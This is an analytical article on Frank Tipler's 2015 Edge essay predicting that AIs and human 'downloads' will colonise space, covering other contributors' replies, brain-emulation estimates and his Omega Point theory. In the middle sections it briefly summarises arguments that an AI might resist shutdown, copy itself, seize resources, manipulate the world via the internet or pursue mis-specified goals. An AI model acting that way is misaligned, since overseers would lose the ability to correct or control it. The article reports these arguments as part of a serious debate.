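# Frank Tipler's 2015 Edge Essay "AI's Will Save Us All"

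## What Tipler argued and how the other contributors answered

In January 2015 the website Edge published "AI's Will Save Us All", an essay of about 450 words on artificial intelligence (AI) by the American physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler argues that the Sun will one day destroy the Earth, that only machine minds can live anywhere else, and that humans will survive by becoming machine minds. He was then professor of mathematical physics at Tulane University and had written *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* with John Barrow. He is also known for the Omega Point theory, according to which life processes an infinite amount of information before the universe ends.

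Every January the literary agent John Brockman, Edge's editor, put a single question to a large circle of scientists, writers and artists. For 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think, and Tipler's essay was one of the replies. Brockman's prompt, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), opened with worries about AI, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence (an intelligence far above that of the ablest humans), the astronomer Martin Rees on "Our Final Hour", and Stephen Hawking's recent remark that full AI could end the human race. He then asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights, and whether "their" society might turn out to be "our" society. He also told contributors to leave out science fiction and movies. Tipler saw nothing to fear, and he thought the machines' society would be ours because we would join it.

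### The argument, premise by premise

Tipler does not number his steps. Put in order, the argument of *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) runs like this:

1. The Sun will destroy the Earth. It will one day engulf the planet and the entire biosphere with it. Tipler gives no date.
2. Humans cannot live off the Earth, and AIs can. No carbon-based animal is adapted to space. AIs are, so AIs and "human downloads" will do the colonizing. A human download is Tipler's name for a human mind run as a program on a computer; most other writers say "upload".
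3. The machines are close. Supercomputers already match the human brain in processing power, and only the programming is missing. In twenty years desktop computers will be as powerful as the supercomputers of 2015, and hackers will solve the programming problem long before any human colony exists on the Moon or Mars.
4. AIs will be peaceful by origin. Tipler credits the psychologist Steven Pinker with establishing that violence falls as technological civilization advances. He puts the fall down to science, which depends on a free and non-violent exchange of ideas. Human violence is a remnant of tribal life. AIs will be "born" as individuals, outside any tribe, and "born" with the scientific attitude, since without it they could not adapt to space.
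5. AIs and humans will not compete, because the AIs will leave. Humans need a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, and AIs will have the whole universe. Tipler compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated and which almost all of us left.
6. Humans can become downloads. The technology should arrive at about the same time as AI, and a download can think as fast as an AI.
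7. So "The AI's will save us all." When the end is near, anyone still alive who does not want to die will have to become a download. The biosphere, or as much of it as the downloads wish to preserve, will go with them.

Premises 1 and 2 alone suggest that humans will go extinct, because machines would be in space while people stayed on a dying planet. Human survival depends on premise 6. If nobody can make a download, or if a download is not the person it copies, the AIs survive and no human does. Premises 4 and 5 cover the time when humans and AIs exist side by side. Tipler seems to offer each as a sufficient reason not to worry, since even warlike AIs would have no quarrel with us once they left, and peaceful AIs would do no harm if they stayed.

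That time could be very long. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, says the Earth has billions of years left, while Tipler expects AI in about twenty. The Sun is therefore no reason to hurry, and Tipler does not claim it is. He predicts that anyone who wants to can join the AIs early, and that everyone who wants to live will eventually have to. He never says that people ought to, although "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" sounds like advice.

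Two of his remarks are hard to reconcile with premise 5. He says the AIs may take apart the Moon and Mars, but gives no reason why they would spare Earth, where they start. He also says a download can compete with AIs if it wants to, which is odd if the universe has so much room that there is nothing to compete for. The Rift Valley comparison is also loose, since millions of people live there today.

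### The other answers

Edge published 186 written answers. Its list also has a 187th entry, a picture by the artist Katinka Matson, and names 192 people because four of the answers had more than one author. Other published counts vary. io9's *Edge Asks The Intellects* (2015) gives the count as 182 at the top but links to all 186 at the bottom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, put the number at "nearly 200" in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, and the press notices that Edge collected give figures from 175 to 192.

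The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, one of the contributors, wrote in *Edge Essay* (2015), a post on his own site, that they did not see each other's responses before submitting. So none of them was replying to Tipler, even where a response looks like a reply.

### Whether thinking machines are coming

The physicist Freeman Dyson denied premise 3. In his three-sentence answer, *I Could Be Wrong* (2015), he said he did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, as he often was, his thoughts were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question was irrelevant. He gave no argument for his view. If he was right, Tipler's argument gets no further than premise 1, and Earth is doomed with nobody equipped to leave it.

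In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker accepted that a machine could in principle duplicate and exceed the human mind, but doubted that anyone would ever have the sustained economic motive to build one. As an analogy, he noted that inventing the car did not involve duplicating the horse. He also mocked forecasts of human-level AI for always putting it 15 to 25 years away, and Tipler's forecast of twenty years is in the middle of that range.

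The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre (2015) disagreed with Tipler about what it would take to find the program. He put the chance of general-purpose AI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. The one example we have of technological intelligence, he reasoned, came out of millions of generations of creatures interacting with a rich environment, and reproducing the result might take nearly as much computation as evolution used. That is vastly more than a single working brain uses, which is what Tipler compares a supercomputer with. On Aguirre's view, Tipler had treated the part of the job that needs the most computation as a detail for hackers to work out.

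Other contributors fell in between. The founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that human-level AI was not imminent and that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which is not far from Tipler's estimate. Bostrom declined to name a date because there was little information to base one on. The theoretical physicist Garrett Lisi thought computers might pass the brain in raw power before the middle of the century, which is later than Tipler thought. But he also thought the programming problem might not need solving, because a fast enough computer could simulate a human brain. If AI were built that way, the AI and the human download would be almost the same technology, and Tipler's remark that they are "basically the same organism" would be close to literally true.

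### Rees and the long future

Rees agreed with Tipler about who will live in space. He argued that Earth's biosphere doesn't constrain advanced AI and is far from the best place for it, and that machines will have the most room to build in interplanetary and interstellar space. In his view, chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, possibly to about what we have now, but silicon has no such limits. He saw human thought, on a scale of billions of years, as a brief and primitive forerunner of a machine culture that will spread far beyond the Earth.

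This amounts to premise 2, but Rees gets there without premise 1. He argues that machines will take over the future because they think better and because space suits them. That would hold even if the Sun burned for ever, which arguably makes his version stronger. Rees wrote that cautious people expect this to take centuries where others expect decades, but that either is an instant compared with the time ahead. Tipler's long-range argument could also survive a large error in premise 3. If AI took another five hundred years, the downloads would still have time to leave the Earth before the Sun destroyed it.

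Rees was less reassuring than Tipler. He asked whether the machines would stay docile or go "rogue". A very powerful computer that got into the internet could manipulate the rest of the world, and its goals might have nothing to do with human wishes. It might even treat humans as an encumbrance. As the more optimistic possibility, Rees mentioned that people might merge with computers, which is roughly Tipler's premise 6, but he thought they might then dissolve into a common consciousness. Tipler's downloads appear to stay separate persons who can compete with the AIs if they like. Rees's essay shares Tipler's picture of a cosmos filled with machines but gives no particular reason to expect humans in it.

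One other answer on Edge (2015) makes very nearly the same case as Tipler's, but with a hybrid of biology and machine in place of a download. Its author argued that no living species seems suited to surviving beyond planetary and stellar timescales, so humanity needs to combine with AI in some form if it is to outlast its planet. In the long term, the author saw no "us versus them".

### Pinker and the source of peace

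Tipler relies on Pinker for premise 4. That same January, Pinker too argued that fears of computers running amok were a waste of emotional energy. But he did not mention the historical decline of violence, and his reasons are hard to reconcile with Tipler's.

Pinker mainly argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goals come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought people who imagine robots deposing their masters are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. In his view, human despots and killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and intelligence itself does not produce their motives.

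Tipler and Pinker both trace human violence to human ancestry, Tipler to the tribe and Pinker to what he calls testosterone-sensitive circuits, and both infer that a machine without that ancestry will lack the urge to violence. Tipler goes further and argues that AIs will be positively disposed to peace, because they must be good scientists to cope with space. Pinker's principle that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate rules out this inference, because it applies equally to a wish to leave others alone. A machine could be excellent at science and have any aim.

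Pinker expected roboticists to build in safeguards as they went, with the same common sense that already goes into table saws and space heaters. He thought progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage." This half of his reassurance depends on premise 3 being false, or at least on AI arriving gradually and in responsible hands. Tipler instead expects hackers to solve the problem on desktop computers within twenty years, after which the machines leave for space, where no humans would be present to adjust them. So although Tipler can cite Pinker on history, he cannot easily use Pinker's reasons for being calm about AI.

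### Goals that someone has to build in

Several contributors drew the same distinction between goals and intelligence but concluded that AI was a cause for worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, made the fullest case in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He began with David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not by themselves imply statements about what ought to be. On this view, a mind's preferences contain information that its picture of the world does not. For any mind that prefers a galaxy-spanning civilization of happy, varied beings to a universe of paperclips, one can describe another mind with the opposite preference. A capable AI will therefore not acquire good goals just by being capable, and someone has to supply them.

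Yudkowsky argued that doing so is hard because we get what we programmed, which may differ from what we wanted. He imagined an AI that learns its values from pictures of smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and the method passes every test. Once the AI is clever enough to rearrange matter, it covers the universe in tiny molecular smiley-faces.

Yudkowsky did not object to the future Tipler describes. He wrote that silicon minds need not be the slaves of carbon ones forever, and he gave an intergalactic society of strange intelligences as an example of a good outcome. They disagree about whether that future would come about without deliberate effort. Tipler says that AIs will have the non-violent scientific attitude because they could not adapt to space otherwise. Hume's point does not rule out an AI that reasons like an excellent scientist, functions well in a vacuum and has the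 goal of making paperclips.

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, drew a related distinction in his answer on Edge between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and suggested that machines could learn human values by watching what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee matters to the owner, without coming to want coffee itself. Machines have a huge record of human behaviour to learn from, and companies have solid economic reasons to get this right. But Russell describes good behaviour as the result of a research programme, whereas Tipler expects it to come automatically.

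Omohundro comes closest to contradicting Tipler directly. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015), he rejected some people's expectation that intelligent systems will automatically be ethical, because a rational system's goals are completely separable from its reasoning. He added that most systems will serve their purpose better if they avoid being turned off, copy themselves and acquire more computing power and money. This also bears on premise 5. An AI with a use for more resources may well want distant stars, but the size of the universe does not explain why it would pass over what is nearby. Omohundro hoped that cryptography, provably correct software and human values built into the machines' goals could keep such systems under control.

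The physicist Max Tegmark made much the same point about premise 5 with the example of an anthill. Humans do not generally hate ants, but they would destroy an anthill on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) quotes the passage in a review of the printed collection.

Bostrom was less committed than any of these contributors. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015) he wrote that superintelligence could well be the best or the worst thing ever to happen in human history, and that recent work suggested it would be harder to control than one might have supposed. He also allowed that there might be an easy solution, or that things might work out without special effort, which is in effect what Tipler predicts.

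### Other optimists, and doubts about downloads

Lisi, also a physicist, was mostly hopeful too, but for reasons that Tipler would have to reject. He expected machines to compete for resources and survival in Darwinian fashion. Superintelligence will be expensive at first and use enormous amounts of electricity, so the machines will have to earn money. Those that run corporations will do so by mostly obeying the law and selling people things they want. They will be motivated to cater to humans, he wrote, "at least for a while". But he thought that governments, not corporations, would probably operate the first superintelligent machines, and that alarmed him far more. Governments make their own laws, and a superintelligence at the head of one could go very badly. Lisi therefore denies premise 4 and, since his machines stay on Earth doing business, premise 5 as well.

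Two other contributors supported something like premise 4. Dirk Helbing, whom MIRI's guide excerpts, believed that thinking machines would eventually follow ethical principles, and might do better to evolve their own than to adopt ours, since they would learn that cooperation and diversity are beneficial. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that intelligent machines will try to keep their options open, and that destructive acts reduce those options because they are hard to undo. Like Tipler, both argue that competence leads to good conduct. Unlike Tipler, Wissner-Gross also suggested a safeguard, which was to design machines to maximize humanity's freedom of action instead of their own.

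In *Yes, But* (2015), the physicist Neil Gershenfeld took the extreme claims that AI is "our salvation or damnation" as a sign that the debate was about to become irrelevant. Tipler's title is a clear example of the salvation claim.

Two other contributors made claims that contradict premise 6, though neither was discussing Tipler or space. Noga Arikha, a historian of ideas, wrote that no amount of microtechnology will recreate the biology on which our brains depend, and that a person's thinking is inseparable from having a body and emotions. The computer scientist David Gelernter held that happiness is the state of a physical object and so lies outside the universe of computation. Both only sketched their arguments. But an error in premise 6 would do the most damage to Tipler's case, because nobody would be saved even if premises 1 to 5 were all true.

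### Reception

Tipler's essay seems to have drawn no published reply. Nova magazine featured it alongside eleven other answers, according to Edge. MIRI's guide excerpts only the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, so it leaves Tipler out. Häggström, who had read only a minority of the pieces, praised Yudkowsky, was disappointed in the philosopher Daniel Dennett and did not mention Tipler. He quoted Tegmark's list of the loudest ill-informed views about AI, which includes "Humans deserve to be replaced". That item does not describe Tipler's view, since he makes no claim about what humans deserve and expects them to go along with the machines.

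## Machine minds, human downloads and Tipler's timetable

In the essay, Tipler says that "a simple calculation" shows supercomputers have matched the human brain, but he does not give the calculation. He had published one in 1994, in a book on the Omega Point theory, and presumably had something like it in mind.

### The simple calculation

The 1994 calculation starts from 10 billion neurons with about 100,000 connections each, or 10¹⁵ connections in all. Tipler assumes each connection stores one bit, so the brain's memory is 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes). He also assumes that between 1% and 10% of the neurons are firing at any one time, about 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one arithmetic step, the lower percentage gives a speed of 10 gigaflops, or ten billion arithmetic steps a second. If each connection does a step per firing, the higher percentage gives, he says, 10 teraflops,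 or ten trillion steps a second.

That last number looks like a slip. A tenth of 10¹⁵ connections, each working 100 times a second, makes 10¹⁶ steps a second, which is a thousand times Tipler's figure. But he had another reason to settle on 10 teraflops, because the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached the same number by estimating how much processing the retina does and scaling up to the whole brain. Tipler also mentions a much higher figure from the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz, who allowed 10 million flops for simulating a single neuron, or 100,000 teraflops for the brain, though Schwartz thought this was probably too much.

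China's Tianhe-2 was the fastest supercomputer at the time of the essay, at 33.86 petaflops, or 33,860 teraflops, according to TOP500's *November 2014* ranking (2014). A decade later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that simulating a human-scale brain would take about 10 exaflops, or 10 million teraflops, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Flops | Tianhe-2 by comparison |
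|---|---|---|
| One step per firing neuron | 10¹⁰ | 3.4 million times as fast |
| Tipler's and Moravec's figure | 10¹³ | 3,400 times as fast |
| One step per connection, recalculated | 10¹⁶ | 3.4 times as fast |
| Schwartz's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | a third as fast |
| Human-scale simulation, 2025 estimate | 10¹⁹ | 1/300 as fast |

So Tipler's claim holds on his own figure, even with the slip corrected, but it fails on the two highest estimates. None of these numbers is secure. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. They cite a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ flops.

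Tipler also uses the same figure, 10 teraflops, for both an AI and a human download. The high estimates are for the computing power needed to imitate neurons, and a program might think very well without doing that. That figure could therefore be a reasonable guess for an AI but far too low for a download, which has to reproduce one particular brain.

The hardware for the larger job may already exist. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts the fastest machine of November 2026 at 2.198 exaflops, less than a quarter of the 2025 estimate. But the ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, and the companies that train AI mostly keep their computers off the list. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI could in theory exceed 100 exaflops in the low-precision arithmetic that they assume for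 brains.

### The forecasts and the record

In 1994 Tipler reported a consensus among experts that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 1,000 teraflops by 2002. This forecast was much too optimistic. Japan's Earth Simulator, one of the leading machines of its day, had 41 teraflops in 2004, which still exceeded Tipler's figure for the brain. He also expected personal computers costing a few thousand dollars to reach 10 teraflops by 2030. Graphics cards for gaming passed that speed years ago, though in lower-precision arithmetic.

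The 2015 forecast is bolder, since it puts the power of a 2015 supercomputer on a desk by about 2035. In the book, Tipler cited Moravec's observation that desktop machines trail the fastest ones by about thirty years, which would give 2045. He does not explain why he shortened the lag to twenty, but the forecast may still turn out right. The best gaming cards of 2025 reach roughly 100 teraflops, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite a threefold rise in peak hardware speed every two years. At that pace, a desktop would match Tianhe-2 around 2036.

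Memory is further behind. Tipler thought in 1994 that memory was already adequate and that speed was the barrier, but since then speed has grown much faster than the capacity to store and move data. The Blackwell Ultra, a recent data-centre chip, holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take more than 400 of them to hold the 125 terabytes that Tipler assigned to one brain.

Tipler did well at predicting when AI would arrive. In the book he expected machines as intelligent as people in "thirty-odd years", which means from the mid-2020s on, and his essay implies about 2035. By December 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Dyson's forecast has been much less accurate. Whether these systems are as intelligent as people depends on the test. In 1994 Tipler said he would call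 a machine a person only if it could converse like one for days, weeks and years, and no model released in 2026 has been around long enough to be tested that way.

Tipler was wrong that hackers with desktop computers would solve the programming problem. A few large companies did most of the work, by training programs on enormous quantities of data in data centres. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a Google cluster of 50,944 chips in 2023 and the 100,000 processors of Colossus. Hobbyists can run smaller models at home, but they could not have trained the leading ones there. Aguirre was right that finding the program would take vastly more computation than running it. But the search took far less computation than he feared, and his 10% chance of general-purpose AI within thirty years now looks much too low.

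Tipler's remaining prediction about timing, that AI would come before any colony on the Moon or Mars, has held up easily, since no such colony exists.

### Who can live in space

The absence of colonies does not show that humans can't live off the Earth. People have spent months at a time on space stations, using air, water and food that they recycle or bring from Earth. Tipler is surely right that no animal is adapted to space, but humans were not adapted to the Arctic either, and they live there with equipment. Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that no equipment will ever let humans live in space.

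His own book counts against that claim. In it he proposed sending small robot probes to other solar systems, where they could use local material to build anything, including copies of themselves. On arrival a probe would make human egg cells from stored genetic information, grow them in artificial wombs and have robot nannies bring up the children in a space habitat. No human would cross interstellar space, which agrees with the essay, but flesh-and-blood humans would live in other solar systems. If that is possible, people living when the Earth nears its end could preserve their species without downloading, though they would not survive themselves.

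AIs aren't adapted to space yet either. They run on chips from some of the most complex factories on Earth, and they need power, cooling and repairs. In 1994 Tipler proposed solving this with self-copying probes, which he called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a 1980 NASA study he cited, such machines were possible within twenty years, given the money, but nobody has built one. Even an AI that can prove theorems depends on the Earth as much as we do if it can't make its own spare parts, so premise 2 requires an advance in manufacturing that the essay leaves out.

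### What a download is

The idea of a human download comes from the fact that one computer can imitate another. A laptop can run a program that behaves exactly like an old games console, and the console's games then work just as they did on the original. In the book, Tipler calls these layers "levels of implementation" and a perfect imitation an emulation. He argues that a human being has only a finite number of possible states, so a large enough computer could emulate a person.

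The book also defines a program as "uploaded" when it moves to a higher level and "downloaded" when it moves to a lower one. Tipler describes an emulated person as being at a higher level than we are now, so by his definition someone who enters a computer is an upload. By 2015 he had switched to "download", perhaps in the everyday sense of copying a file.

Tipler calls AIs and human downloads "basically the same organism", apparently because both are programs. Neither needs oxygen, and both can go wherever a computer can. In 1994 he calculated that a 100-gram probe, storing one bit per atom, could carry a simulated city of 10,000 people.

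But two programs can run in the same environment and have little else in common. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the same research, describes modern AI as "fundamentally different from brains". Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Developers built the AI of 2026 by training it on text and other data, without copying a brain. Progress in AI is therefore weak evidence that human downloads are close.

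The difference also affects Tipler's claim that a download can think as fast as an AI. A download has to do everything its original brain did, useful or not, while an AI's designers can leave out what they don't need. The download would probably be slower on the same hardware, so anyone who joined the machines to compete with them might need a much bigger computer.

### How near brain emulation is

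The usual plan for brain emulation is to record the activity of a living brain, slice and image it after death to find its wiring, and then build a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on all three steps in 2025.

Nobody had recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. The best attempts covered about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300, and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. In humans, a single probe can follow around 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once.

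Wiring diagrams were further along. Researchers had completed one for the worm and, nearly forty years later, one for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail for a wiring diagram was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 of the neurons, spending more than three and a half hours on each. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take one person around 150 million years of full-time work.

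That figure mostly shows that people will not do the checking by hand. Automation has already cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At $1 each, the total would be $86 billion, which a group of governments could fund. Projections for mammals have varied widely, however. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion for humans to proofread.

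Recording is the harder problem, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of about a millimetre. Researchers also cannot take years to image a living brain, as they can with dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that for mammals, researchers will have to learn to infer what neurons do from how they look, and nobody yet knows how. Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, including one that ran on 14,000 graphics processors, but they use simplified neurons and do not copy any actual person's wiring. Even the models behind the team's own hardware estimates leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so a download built that way could not form new memories.

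*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says emulations of insects and small fish are possible within the decade. For human emulation, it envisions governments and industry starting a joint project on the scale of CERN "in about a decade or more". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

Tipler expected human downloads at "about the same time" as AI. A gap of a few decades would matter a lot to people now alive, who would have to share the Earth with AIs without being able to join them. AI might shorten the gap, since it already does much of the work of tracing neurons and may eventually do much of the science. In that case the AIs would have to come first, and people would depend on them, or on whoever controls them, to make the downloads.

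### Whether the download is the person

Mapping a brain in this way destroys it, so someone who did this to avoid death would survive only if the resulting program were the same person.

Tipler says it would be, and in the book he defends the pattern theory of identity. On this view, a person is a pattern of information, and anything with a close enough copy of the pattern is that person, whatever it is made of and however it came about. The rival view is that identity requires physical continuity, an unbroken history linking the later person to the earlier one. The philosopher Antony Flew held that even a perfect replica could not be the original. He wrote that punishing a replica for the original's crimes would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did.

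Tipler replied that twins have different memories and therefore different patterns. He then appealed to physics. Mixing two different gases can yield useful energy, in his example enough to run a 40-watt bulb for an hour, but mixing two samples of the same gas yields none. Quantum mechanics explains this by treating particles in the same state as indistinguishable, so that swapping them changes nothing. Tipler concluded that two humans in the same quantum state would be the same person.

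Suppose, though, that a scanner could copy a woman's brain without harming it. She walks out of the clinic, and her download wakes up in a computer. Both remember going in, but from then on they have different experiences, so by Tipler's own argument about twins they soon become two people. If the Sun is about to destroy the Earth and only the download is on a spacecraft, the woman will still die, and the survival of something with her memories would be little comfort to her.

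The physics does not help her, because indistinguishable things can still be two things. Swapping the two electrons in a helium atom makes no difference, but the atom still has two electrons. Tipler's argument somewhat weakens Flew's, because if two copies really are in the same state, neither has a better claim to be the original, but it does not show that the copies are one person.

It also applies only to exact copies. Tipler estimates that an exact quantum description of a human being could take around 10⁴⁵ bits, compared with 10¹⁵ for the contents of a brain. Under quantum mechanics, no machine can duplicate an arbitrary unknown state. The downloads researchers are working towards would be much rougher copies, so the gas experiment does not apply to them.

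For rough copies Tipler had a different argument, and I think it is the better one.

Our bodies constantly replace their atoms with others from food, and our memories are incomplete and partly reconstructed. We already survive as approximate patterns, so a download as accurate as the body's daily upkeep should count as survival too. A defender of continuity can answer that the body replaces itself gradually, with each stage causing the next, and never produces two people who could each claim to be the original. A download made by replacing neurons one at a time might satisfy both sides, but one made by slicing a dead brain would not.

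Flew softened his position in 1990, saying it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to exact copies of living people if such copies ever existed. Tipler took this as conceding the main point. But deciding how to use a word would not help the woman outside the clinic know what to expect.

Another question is how much of a person is in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues give evidence on both sides. Motor skills are tuned to a particular body, and hormones shape mood and temperament, which supports Arikha's point about the body. But people lose limbs and receive artificial cochleas without becoming someone else. The objection about the body seems less serious than the one about copies, since a computer that can simulate a brain could presumably simulate some sort of body too.

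### When the Earth ends

In the 1994 book, Tipler wrote that the Sun would swell and engulf Earth in about 7 billion years. Life would die out earlier, in 900 million to 1.5 billion years, because the brightening Sun would either make the surface too hot or reduce carbon dioxide below what plants need.

Current estimates are similar. Astronomers generally expect complex life to last about another one to two billion years, and the Sun to reach its greatest size in 7 to 8 billion years. They are not quite certain that the Sun will swallow the Earth, because it will lose mass as it swells, which will widen the Earth's orbit. Premise 1 does not depend on this, since the Earth will be lifeless long before then.

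Even on the earliest of these dates, humanity could spend a thousand years making sure that AI was safe before building any more of it, and use up only about one part in 900,000 of the remaining time. If the wait reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, that improvement would barely shorten the time left before the Sun becomes a threat.

In the book, Tipler called the doom of the Earth the fundamental reason for allowing people to build intelligent machines. If premise 2 is right, this is a fair argument against a permanent ban, but it gives no reason to accept any risk from AI in this century that a later start would avoid. Someone who hopes to become a download before dying of old age does have a reason to hurry, but that reason doesn't depend on the Earth being doomed.

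## How the essay relates to the Omega Point theory

Since the 1980s, Tipler had worked on how life could survive the end of the universe, and the dying Sun is a local version of that problem. According to his solution, the Omega Point theory, life will spread through the entire universe, steer its final collapse, and think infinitely many thoughts in the finite time before the end. The essay leaves all of this out, although Tipler was still defending the theory in 2024.

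### The theory, step by step

The Omega Point theory starts by treating life as information processing. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) counts as alive anything that encodes information preserved by natural selection, and he defines a person as a program that can pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. He expected readers to find this bleak, and answered that love and worship are still love and worship, though they depend on processing in the brain much as they depend on food. By these definitions, life can exist wherever physics permits computation, and nowhere else.

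Next, life has to spread throughout the universe, carried by self-copying probes. Tipler first used these probes in an argument about aliens. In *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, Williams (2026) recounts that Tipler and the physicist Michael Hart reasoned that any older civilization would have filled the galaxy with such probes long ago. We see none, so we are probably alone, and filling the universe would be up to our descendants.

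The third step needs a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Most such collapses produce event horizons, boundaries that no signal can cross, which would divide a universe-wide mind. But Tipler (1994) points out in *The Physics of Immortality* that the collapse is chaotic, so small pushes have enormous effects later. Life could use such pushes to make the universe contract first in one direction and then in another, so that light could keep crossing it. If no horizons form, every history ends at the same point on the mathematical boundary of spacetime. Tipler named this point the Omega Point, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

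In the fourth step, Tipler fits an infinite life into a finite time. Suppose a mind's first thought takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter of a second, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so the mind has infinitely many thoughts in two seconds and never experiences a last one. Tipler measures the length of a life by the number of thoughts in it, so by his measure this mind lives forever.

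Thinking requires more and more power as the universe collapses. Irreversibly storing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of a collapsing universe rises without limit. If it doubles from one thought to the next, each thought needs twice as much energy and has half the time to happen, so it needs four times the power. In Tipler's theory, the collapse supplies this power. The universe shrinks at different rates in different directions, which makes radiation hotter in some directions than in others, and an engine can run on the temperature difference.

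Memory must also grow without limit, since a computer with a fixed memory eventually repeats itself. That memory must be stored in something that can survive temperatures that would destroy any atom. And there must be no shortest possible length or time, because Tipler expects almost all of the computing to happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), a scale at which nobody has tested any theory of gravity.

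The last computers could emulate everyone who ever lived. Light from every past event would converge on the Omega Point and might carry the necessary records. Where records were missing, unlimited computing power could emulate every possible human being, since the number of possible human states is finite. According to the pattern theory of identity, the copies would be the people who died. Tipler calls the Omega Point God because life there would be everywhere, control all matter and know everything.

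### Origins

Tipler got the idea from Dyson. In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson had calculated that life in an ever-expanding universe could survive for ever on a finite store of energy, provided it adapted to the growing cold by thinking more and more slowly. Tipler wondered whether life could also last for ever in a collapsing universe, and found that it would have to think faster and faster.

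Tipler and Barrow worked out the conditions in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), where they also introduced a "final anthropic principle," which holds that once information processing appears in the universe, it never dies out. In his 1989 paper, Tipler added the theology and listed predictions, the first being that the universe must be closed (finite in size). In his 1994 book, he presented the theory to a general audience and declared theology a branch of physics.

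### The universe speeds up

Four years later, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The usual explanation is dark energy, a poorly understood property of empty space that drives galaxies apart. If the acceleration never stops, the universe will not collapse and there will be no Omega Point. Tipler told the journalist John Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), that he had predicted an acceleration, but during the contracting phase. He called this the worst mistake of his life and admitted that "most of my predictions were wrong".

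Tipler kept the theory, however. In Prisco (2002), *Interview with Frank. J. Tipler (Nov. 2002)*, he agreed that endless acceleration would refute it, but said that life would cancel the acceleration as it spread. He explained how in a July 2005 lecture, published with an exchange between him and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as Tipler and Kurzweil (2006), *The Physics of Immortality, Threats to Terran Society, & Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*. He said that the Standard Model of particle physics allows a proton and an electron to annihilate into two photons. If life did this to enough matter, the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would settle into its lowest state and the acceleration would stop. Annihilation would also give life a much better source of energy than hydrogen fusion, because it would release all of the energy in the matter's mass instead of only 0.7%. Tipler thought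 "human download AI technology" might manage this fairly soon.

Kurzweil asked whether the speed of light was really a limit. He thought intelligence might fill the universe in centuries if there was a way around it, and suggested wormholes, but otherwise it would need billions of years. Tipler answered that wormholes contradict known physics and that his own process would not work if they existed. In his account, life would have to wait for the universe to collapse, when light could cross it infinitely many times as it shrank.

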